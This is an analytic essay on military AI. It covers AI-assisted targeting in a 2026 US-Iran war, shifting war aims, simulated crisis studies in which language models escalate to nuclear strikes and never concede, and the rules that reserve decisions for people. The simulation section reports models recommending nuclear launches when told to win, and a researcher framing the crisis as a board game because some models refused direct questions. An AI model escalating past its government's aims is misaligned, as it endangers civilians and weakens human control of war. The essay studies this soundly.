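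Experience with AI may reduce the problem. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The Pentagon plans to put leading models "directly in the hands of" three million personnel, according to its January 2026 strategy memo, and many of them will know only a little about AI. These experiments did not test intelligence officers at war, and trained analysts may do better, or worse if they have less time.

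Officials caught the mistake about the ship, while the commanders who approved the Minab strike had disregarded a warning. The most likely explanation is that someone had the time and inclination to recheck the report about the ship. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common standard for catching them. The cases that reach the press may also be unrepresentative, because an error that nobody catches may never be identified as an AI error.

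### Aims that changed during the war

The United States began the war without a settled purpose, and Schmitt traces how its declared aims changed. Trump urged Iranians to take over their government, which implied regime change. Within days Vice President JD Vance called regime change "incidental" to preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio emphasised Iran's missiles and navy. The White House then settled on four aims: destroying Iran's ballistic missiles, destroying its navy, ending its support for allied armed groups and ensuring that it never acquired a nuclear weapon. It later added reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which had been open when the war began, and reduced the nuclear aim to an agreement to constrain Iran's programme.

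| Declared aim | What had happened by the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Change the regime | Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded his father, and the IRGC took over much of the power |
| Destroy the missiles | American strikes reduced Iran's arsenal, but it could still attack bases and Gulf states |
| Destroy the navy | American forces damaged or destroyed more than 155 vessels, but small boats, mines and drones still threatened shipping |
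| End support for allied groups | Iran came to depend on such groups more, in Schmitt's judgement |
| Prevent a nuclear weapon | No inspectors had verified the location of Iran's enriched uranium |
| Reopen the strait | Many ships crossed under American protection, but attacks on them continued |

The administration had plenty of control on most of the four checks. It had alternatives, since Schmitt and others call this a war of choice, and it revised its aims freely, perhaps too freely. It did worse on understanding. Schmitt lists assumptions that proved wrong, including that Khamenei's death would break the regime, that Iran would see the war as limited, and that Iran would not close the strait.

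The evidence is mixed on whether a different aim would have changed what the forces did. CENTCOM's fact sheets for 12 March, 28 March and 6 April all describe the military task as striking targets to "dismantle the Iranian regime's security apparatus". That wording could fit regime change, the destruction of Iran's missiles, or nearly any other aim that officials had mentioned. CENTCOM may have had more exact orders that it did not publish, but a targeting officer could not use a task this broad to decide which strikes to leave out. After the ceasefire collapsed in July, however, the aim did affect the targets. Just Security describes a shift toward the infrastructure that Iran used to threaten shipping.

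The same government had fought a more limited campaign against Iran about eight months earlier. In Operation Midnight Hammer, in June 2025, American bombers attacked Iranian nuclear sites, including the underground plant at Fordow. A RUSI commentary argues that people had made the decisive choices years in advance, when they designed the weapon and the mission, so little depended on judgement under time pressure. The purpose was narrow, and the means suited it. But the strikes did not end the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. Trump said they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capability, then went to war partly over that same programme. A clear aim makes it easier to judge whether a campaign has worked, but it does not guarantee success.

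### Why the strikes did not bring a settlement

Schmitt gives the best-developed explanation, arguing in Just Security that the US government never matched its means to its ends. Regime change would have needed ground forces and a plan for who would govern afterwards, and the United States had prepared neither. Each new aim also required different targets, so the bombing was spread too thinly to be decisive.

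Schmitt adds that the United States lost much of its leverage on the first night. A government can use the threat of killing a leader to win concessions, but it loses that leverage once it kills him, and the killing convinces his successors that they are fighting for survival. The opening attack came faster than Iran could respond, but the United States had no follow-on operation ready to exploit the confusion, so the advantage soon faded. He contrasts this with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when early strikes on the leadership helped coalition forces attack the Republican Guard more quickly.

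Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former American diplomat, puts more weight on the technology. He told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Target counts can mislead as body counts did in Vietnam. Officials' statements give his claim some support. Trump called the campaign "very far ahead of schedule" within days, and Cooper said that American forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region.

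However, we don't know what leaders believed in private, and governments boasted about bombing long before AI. The CNA commentary *Iran is ending the dream of remote-controlled war* suggests that detailed AI-generated target packages could have made the war look quick and low-risk before it began. If so, automation affected the most important decision, whether to fight, without pressure from a faster enemy. The pre-war briefings would show whether this happened, but they are not public.

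The defence analyst John Arquilla blames a much older mistake, trying to win by strategic bombing. In *In Iran, air power fails America once again* (2026) and *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, he places the war in a long history of such failed attempts, and AI did not make this one succeed. Schmitt's own evidence supports part of this. German arms production rose through 1944 despite Allied bombing. The political scientist Robert Pape studied more than 30 air campaigns and found that bombing works best when it convinces an enemy that its military plan cannot succeed, and has a much weaker record when it is used to inflict pain or kill leaders.

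If Arquilla is right, a clear purpose would not have been enough to make regime change work from the air, but it might have led the government to choose a goal that air power could achieve. His explanation also fits Cooper's reported warning in July. American officials had made similar remarks about targets during the wars in Korea and Afghanistan, when both enemies still had reasons to fight. Better targeting software can bring a campaign sooner to the point where few targets are left.

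Jon Duffy, a retired naval officer, objects in the Los Angeles Times that this account is too lenient toward the military. Schmitt calls the air campaign tactically impressive, but Duffy argues it also failed by military standards. By mid-April, Iranian attacks had hit at least 228 buildings and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. A drone killed six soldiers at a command post in Kuwait that had no overhead protection. An Army investigation later found that the military had made every effort to prevent those deaths, but some of the families dispute this.

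Duffy also describes a severe shortage of munitions. By the sixth month of the war, American forces had used:

- virtually all of their two main types of long-range Army missile
- nearly half of their Tomahawk cruise missiles
- 65 percent of their Patriot interceptors and at least 38 percent of their THAAD interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles.

The United States was using these weapons faster than it could replace them, which limited its options in Iran and left it weaker elsewhere. The historian Phillips O'Brien, in *AI And War Is Being Oversold Right Now*, expects replacement to take many years and argues that AI was not decisive. Generating another thousand targets with software takes little effort, but it doesn't increase the supply of missiles to hit them. Ammunition therefore limited the war, as it had for Israel in Gaza, though no minister had chosen that limit.

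Duffy's evidence shows that better political direction alone would not have protected the bases or refilled the stockpiles. However, how to judge several of his examples depends on the aim. Sinking Iran's larger warships was a success if the aim was to destroy its navy, but achieved much less if it was to keep the strait open. Schmitt's explanation therefore still accounts for most of the outcome. Feldstein's may explain why leaders took so long to notice.

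### How Iran gave the United States a new aim

Iran changed what the United States was fighting for, even though it had no system to match Maven. After Khamenei died, Iran's leaders appear to have seen the war as a fight for survival and to have accepted very heavy losses. They attacked Gulf states, oil facilities and American bases, and closed the strait. In the imagined war over the province, state A drops its restraints when state B threatens to depose its government, because A then has far more to lose. Iran behaved much like state A, and neither the American threat nor the Iranian response required automation.

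Faster targeting gave the United States little help against this response. Just Security points out that Iran could deter shipping just by maintaining a credible threat, so sinking most of its boats did not reopen the strait. AVDD's *Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, a roundup of news reports, cites a British naval monitor's count of 17 attacks on ships there between 1 and 25 November. CENTCOM said that more than 4,000 commercial ships had crossed under American protection in recent months. Yet the region's oil flows fell from 15 or 16 million barrels a day in October to about 13 million in early November, partly because of the attacks and partly because of disruption to a Saudi pipeline.

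This is a case of reciprocal action over the aim, though a weaker one than Clausewitz imagined, because Iran left the United States with more than one possible aim. Trump could have accepted Iranian control over shipping, or a worse nuclear agreement than he wanted, but with high oil costs and a serious loss of prestige. Continuing the war was also politically damaging. O'Connor reports that Trump and Vance both acknowledged that it had probably contributed to the Republicans' defeats in the elections of 3 November.

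By early December it was unclear what would lead the United States to stop. Trump said he no longer needed an agreement, but the blockade and the sanctions continued. Ya Libnan, which reposted a CBS report, describes the sanctions as an attempt to force Iran to reopen the strait. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the United States would not relent until Iran understood that it would never be allowed to obtain a nuclear weapon. Iran could reopen the strait by letting ships through, which anyone could verify. Bessent's condition depends on what Iran's leaders believe, and he did not say what would convince him that they had understood.

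## How AI models pursue a state's aims in simulated crises

In the war with Iran, people chose the strategy and software helped them find targets. But a language model can also recommend what to threaten, what to offer and whether to keep fighting. If a government took such advice, its control of the war would depend partly on whether the advice continued to serve the political purpose, allowed for limited results and favored stopping once they were achieved. Researchers have tested models in many simulated crises, though mostly to see how readily they escalate.

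### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The paper had not been peer-reviewed when it came out, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

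On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Eight were concessions, such as proposing a ceasefire or pulling troops back.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets near the fighting. No model chose a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any model took, in about 7 percent of choices, was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Payne doesn't count this as a concession, although it would be one for a side that had gained ground.

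The figure of 20 games makes nuclear strikes seem more common than they were, because an average game involved about 31 choices. If each choice had a 10 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96 percent of games would include at least one. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* notes that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11 percent of its actions.

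The post also criticises the simulation's accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one but never with a milder one. They could happen once the model had taken any nuclear step, even a threat. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks happened this way, and Gemini chose the third deliberately. Payne reports this but includes the accidents in his totals, which therefore somewhat overstate how far the models chose to escalate. The accidents can't explain why no model ever made a concession.

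### How deadlines changed the results

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won. The win counts in the table exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Share of all its games with tactical nuclear use |
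|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |

Of the models tested, GPT-5.2 changed its behavior most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. In a 15-turn contest over mineral rights, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", launched a tactical strike and won.

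However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the games without them. In one, both sides were told that whoever hesitated faced total annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that the enemy was planning to overthrow the government and that "all options must be considered". A model that used nuclear weapons in these games was partly following the prompt. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios.

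*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) gives cleaner evidence. Its models repeatedly faced a security dilemma, in which each side may attack because it fears that the other will. War broke out in 65 percent of the basic games, 42.5 percent of the games in which the models could send each other messages, and all of the games with a fixed end. Game theory predicts that a fixed end will encourage war, because nobody can retaliate after the last round. Each side expects an attack in that round and so has reason to attack in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The effect is therefore probably real, but a person playing to win under the same rules might behave similarly.

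### What the rules had already decided

In Payne's games, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Civilian deaths did not affect the score. If state A played such a game over the province, it could not end the game with a treaty that gave it half, because the only agreed ending was for one side to surrender. A concession usually lost territory and brought nothing in return. The models' refusal to concede is therefore weak evidence of how they would act if they could trade a concession for peace.

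The scoring in *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game between two models, discourages peace even more directly. A win earns three points, and a peace agreement earns each side one point. Models accepted one of 14 peace proposals and three of 46 ceasefires. If a defeat scores nothing, a model should refuse peace whenever it thinks its chance of winning is better than one in three. Two evenly matched sides can each expect 1.5 points from fighting on, so both should refuse. Together they earn three points from war and two from peace. A real war, however, destroys some of what they are fighting over, and Fearon's argument that there should be a settlement both governments prefer to war depends on that destruction.

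Models also behaved differently in the same scenario, so the rules don't explain everything. In a crisis that tested each side's credibility with its allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in that scenario, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the game lasted all 40 turns. In another game without a deadline, GPT-5.2 described its objective as regaining territory "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". It limited the harm it would accept in pursuing that objective, although the scoring did not reward it for doing so.

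Payne suspects that this caution came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. He can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. Even if he is right, the caution is conditional, since it gave way under deadlines.

### Earlier tests with models and experts

Much of the research on escalation by language models builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Elbaum and Panter (2025) summarise its design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. In each simulation, one model played eight countries, each with its own history and objectives, and chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. The study tested five models in three starting situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. It ran each combination ten times, for a total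 of 150 simulations. Three of the researchers, Rivera, Mukobi and Reuel, add in a Stanford policy brief that they told the models their actions would have real-world consequences.

All five models escalated at first, and none had de-escalated by the end. GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only one not trained on human feedback, which fits Payne's explanation of GPT-5.2's caution. But all five models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about how current models behave.

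*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with teams of national security experts in a two-move crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or just state the team's decision. The models also failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and preferences, which matters because a government's political aims come from particular people who disagree about what they want.

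Elbaum and Panter reran part of the 2024 experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to be harder to restrain. They added fewer than 50 words asking it to think privately about ways to de-escalate. Its average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model in one neutral starting situation is limited evidence for that conclusion, but the result does show that a short instruction about risk can matter a great deal. They also acknowledge that their simulation could not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so it could not show whether a country had lowered its score by giving up what it was supposed to defend.

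### Tests with newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Payne's tournament with later models, but two studies from August 2026 tested some newer ones in other ways. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest over a resource. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its rival had none, so a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. The prompt included the line "Your leadership expects you to WIN" and did not mention civilians.

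The important situation for political control is the one where Alpha was already ahead and would win without launching. The table shows how often four of the models recommended a launch in 30 English-language attempts at each situation.

| Model | Alpha is losing | The sides are level | Alpha is winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
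| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 launched only when it had no other way to win, so it at least matched its means to the goal in the prompt. GPT-5.2 had lost Payne's open-ended games through caution, but in a final round where it was ordered to win and the enemy could not strike back, it destroyed the rival every time. Touchent also presented the crisis as a board game, because some models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. Destroying an opponent in a board game hurts nobody, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would advise a real government to do the same.

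The language of the prompt also affected some models' decisions, though the aim was the same in every case. When Alpha was winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a further test with English prompts, it launched 93 percent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models showed no language effect, mostly because they nearly always launched in either language.

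*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended use more than 1.9 percent of the time. The models had no territory to win and no score to maximise, which may be one reason they seemed much less prone to escalate than the models in Payne's study. They made only one decision per scenario, so the study can't show whether a model would stop after achieving its aim.

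The models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. Each model answered every prompt five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. An official who asks once may therefore get a recommendation that depends as much on chance as on the government's purpose.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies gave the same country different political purposes while keeping its forces, its enemy and the rules the same. Payne's scenarios varied the stakes, but also the deadline and the instructions. When Jensen and colleagues added a sentence saying that the country's survival was in danger, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often. But whenever they added that sentence, they also added one suggesting a nuclear strike, so the higher stakes may not have been the cause. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of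 War* (2025) gave countries roles such as "revisionist" or "status-quo", but it varied the region of the conflict between sets of games, not the countries' purposes.

Researchers could test this directly with the war over the province. They would tell one group of models playing A that the cabinet wants only the province, a second that it wants to overthrow B's government, and a third that it wants the old border back. After A's army had occupied the province, B would offer to sign it over. A model that follows the cabinet's purpose should accept in the first group and perhaps fight on in the second. In the third, it should offer to withdraw in return for a secure border. The cabinet could also lower its aim halfway through, to see whether the model adjusts. Until someone runs a test like this, we don't know whether models ignore limited aims or have never had a fair chance to pursue one.

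### Whether a machine strategist would pursue only victory

Some writers on future AI expect that a machine strategist would pursue victory without fear, fatigue or second thoughts, and that political purpose would drop out of war. Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, makes part of this argument about a hypothetical system far more intelligent than people. Such a system would face almost no friction and would attack relentlessly, so its enemies would have to prepare to respond in kind. Its users could program it to respect political limits, but policy would have less influence once the fighting began.

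Compagnoni is less certain about a conscious machine, which might have no purpose beyond defending itself. The article imagines two machine commanders that calculate who would win and then destroy their own forces without a battle, so neither would be pursuing victory by any means necessary.

The article was a reply to Baptiste Alloui-Cros, who argued that AI is a tool designed for human problems and that people will always have a choice about the course of a war. The second point is too strong if a government has already delegated its response, as some have with nuclear weapons. But the first helps answer the claim that a machine would pursue only victory, because a machine can't pursue victory until its instructions or training define it. In the experiments, the researchers defined it by telling models to "WIN" or rewarding them for territory.

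This answers the claim that a machine's war would have no purpose, but it doesn't show that the purpose would be the government's. If Payne is right about GPT-5.2, its caution came from a company's training rather than a cabinet's decision. When Jensen and colleagues compared eight models in pairs, 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly in their answers on escalation. A ministry that switched models could therefore receive riskier advice without any minister having decided to take more risk.

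### From simulated leaders to real governments

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games played only by models provide data about models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They suspect that models escalate partly because of the texts they were trained on. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than ending a war or living with defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the training texts. It also doesn't explain why models that were probably trained on much of the same literature differ so much.

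A real leader considering a nuclear strike must weigh retaliation against actual cities, allies who may object and officers who may refuse. In Payne's games, one model played the whole government and faced no real consequences if its country was destroyed. Having several models play the members of a cabinet might not solve this, since Lamparth and colleagues found that the players in their simulated discussions hardly interacted. The rates of nuclear use in these games therefore don't show how often a government would use nuclear weapons, with or without AI advice.

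The results are more relevant to a staff officer who asks a model for a list of options. The officer's wording could influence the list much as the prompts influenced the games. If the officer writes that the enemy must gain no ground, the model may leave out a settlement that the cabinet would have accepted. The officer could reduce this risk by asking several times in different words and requiring every list to include at least one way to end the war.

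## Which decisions states reserve for people

None of the main rules on military AI requires every list of options from a language model to include a way to end the war, though a staff officer can insist on it. The rules deal mostly with weapons and targets. The table groups them, along with some older law, by the decision they reserve for people.

| Decision | Main rules | What they reserve for people |
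|---|---|---|
| Firing a weapon | Laws of war, US Directive 3000.09 | Legal responsibility, and in the US "appropriate" human judgment |
| Choosing a target | Laws of war, national policies | In Britain, the choice itself, though officials have considered dropping this |
| Using nuclear weapons | 2024 US–China statement | The decision to use them |
| Starting a war | UN Charter, national constitutions | Nothing specific to AI |
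| Ending a war | National constitutions, rules on armistices | Nothing specific to AI |

### Firing a weapon and choosing a target

The Pentagon's policy directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a summary from the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, weapons must also have worked reliably under realistic conditions.

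The directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and an article in War on the Rocks calls the common belief that it bans fully autonomous ones a myth. The article argues that the important human judgment comes when someone authorises force, before the weapon goes into action. On this reading, state A's officer could comply by deciding that a drone may attack artillery in one valley for the next two hours.

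The directive also excludes mines, autonomous cyber capabilities and any system that isn't a weapon. Maven recommends targets but doesn't fire weapons, so it seems to fall outside the directive, even though it helped produce the target lists in the war with Iran.

The text may have changed since its 2023 revision. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. Tech Jacks Solutions puts the deadline at about 3 September. It also reports an update, but warns that this may refer to an earlier revision. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

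American doctrine on choosing targets has moved closer to full automation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says American forces may need "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI.

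This is the competitive argument in an official document, but it appears in a chapter about the future, and the word "may" leaves the choice open. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

Congress could set firmer limits. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate version of the annual defence bill that would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. The bill would cover planning software as well as weapons. It would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law, so an administration could no longer drop them on its own. But the bill does not define the judgment it requires, and it had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it.

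### The 2026 strategy and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on 9 January under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". The department told officials to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than using AI that doesn't do quite what its users intend. It also called for contracts that would let the military use AI for any lawful purpose.

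Dominance is an unusual goal because it depends on what other countries do. A government that wants a province can stop once it has taken it, but one that wants to stay ahead has to keep going for as long as its rivals do. Dominance is a goal for buying and developing weapons, though, and the United States could pursue it while fighting for very limited ends.

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, 2026). A four-star officer would lead the command, which would build autonomous and robotic systems and provide them to the rest of the military. Hegseth gave this reason: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026).

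The command is still being set up. Hegseth chose Owen West and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, to guide its first year until he finds a commander, according to Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that project leaders had just set deadlines for establishing it.

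The announced plans don't give the command any say over why the United States fights. But its leaders will have a budget to defend and a reason to argue for more autonomy. The Pentagon has also cut the staff who might urge more caution about civilian deaths.

### Using nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is a political commitment with no inspections or penalties. Even so, each government has a strong reason to keep it whatever the other does, because neither wants its own software to start a nuclear war.

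Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, argues that such promises overlook the information people base their decisions on, and uses the false report about the Chinese ship as his example. A president who launched missiles because of a chatbot's false warning would still have kept the 2024 promise. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming expert at Stanford's Hoover Institution and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their data long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

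The Senate bill would make part of the promise American law by forbidding the military to use AI to decide on the use of nuclear weapons. It might also rule out AI advice to the president, depending on how courts and officials interpret "decide".

### The weapons convention talks

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members ended a five-day review conference in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

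António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a new rule.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome. *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control* (Jaura, 2026) describes the treaty the ICRC wants instead, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restrict where, for how long and against what other autonomous weapons could operate. It would protect many civilians and surrendering soldiers, but it would not affect what the war was for. Unless negotiators widened its scope, it would also not cover software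 that only recommends targets.

News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that existing humanitarian law, including the proportionality test, applies to autonomous weapons even without a new treaty. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as happened with anti-personnel mines. That would avoid the vetoes, but the countries with the most advanced weapons probably wouldn't join.

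### Starting and ending a war

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, the US–China statement covers nuclear use, and the Geneva talks cover conventional weapons. None of them reserves for people the choice of war aims or of the conditions for ending a war. General law and each country's constitution govern that choice.

The UN Charter forbids states to use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, though presidents have often fought without a declaration. Germany's parliament must approve armed deployments abroad and can withdraw its approval, which also gives it some power to end a war. In Britain, Parliament's role rests on custom. Prime Minister David Cameron dropped plans to strike Syria in 2013 after the House of Commons voted against them, but Theresa May ordered strikes there in 2018 without a vote.

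There is less law on ending wars. The US Senate has to consent to a peace treaty, but a president can usually agree to a ceasefire alone. The Hague Regulations of 1907 leave governments to decide when to make peace, but require them to notify their troops of an armistice in good time.

The lack of a special rule for AI may not matter much while nobody proposes to let software declare war, because constitutions already give that power to people. But constitutions mostly settle who decides, not whether that person understands the situation or has a real alternative. If A's cabinet asked a language model what the country's war aims should be and adopted the answer without reading it, the cabinet might still have followed the constitution. And if A's software responded to an attack within ten seconds, parliament could vote only on whether to continue fighting.

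A government could require ministers to write down their termination conditions before they activate automated forces, or it could forbid any automatic reply that could widen the war. The first rule would help only if ministers revisited these conditions as the war changed.

### Whether a supplier may set limits

In 2026 the Pentagon's main dispute over limits on military AI was with a supplier, Anthropic. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Two months later the Pentagon insisted that its model Claude be available for all lawful uses. Anthropic says in a court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans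 and on lethal autonomous warfare.

The talks failed, and on 4 March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The government had usually reserved that label for firms linked to foreign adversaries. It bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon argues that it can't rely on a supplier that refuses lawful military work. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are much broader than the two restrictions Anthropic describes. A democratic argument also supports the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive.

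Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military should make operational decisions. He says the two exceptions concern broad areas of use, and that current AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, so the restrictions evidently allowed a good deal of military work.

The courts have split over the two designations. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work. The government had dropped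 its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version after delivery. But *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the judges found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law does not treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

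Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The administration urged the full court to refuse on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case and rules for Anthropic, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Other federal agencies may still use it.

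Neither ruling settles who ought to limit military AI. The Pentagon's democratic argument would be strongest if a supplier tried to veto a war or demand particular peace terms. Anthropic's two restrictions instead limit methods, and a government that dislikes them can look for another supplier. The Pentagon wants "all lawful uses", which would leave the limits to the law, but Congress has written few specific limits on military AI, so for now the executive largely sets its own.

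Suppliers also influence military decisions without restricting anything. Keating reports that after the Minab strike, Palantir changed its software to recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending targets. A minister can read a written restriction and reject it, but may never notice that a model's training has made its advice more or less cautious.

### Britain and the rules that rivals might ignore

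British officials who considered dropping the requirement that people choose targets argued that adversaries would not follow the same rule. Semafor, which reported the debate in June 2026, adds that other NATO countries were discussing similar changes. It did not report a decision.

In the contest between A and B, however, a side has a better reason to drop a rule if keeping it puts that side at a disadvantage than if its rival merely ignores it. Britain may have such a reason if it expects to face Russian jamming. But it could relax the rule for attacks on tanks and artillery while keeping it for attacks on people. Even if Britain dropped the rule entirely, ministers would still decide whether to fight and on what terms to stop.

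The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines gives some evidence about how governments treat such rules. Britain and most of Europe gave up these mines even though Russia never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty. Russia's refusal to join can't alone explain their decision, because Russia had been outside the treaty from the start. The five countries had come to fear a Russian invasion, which made it riskier to go without mines. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty.

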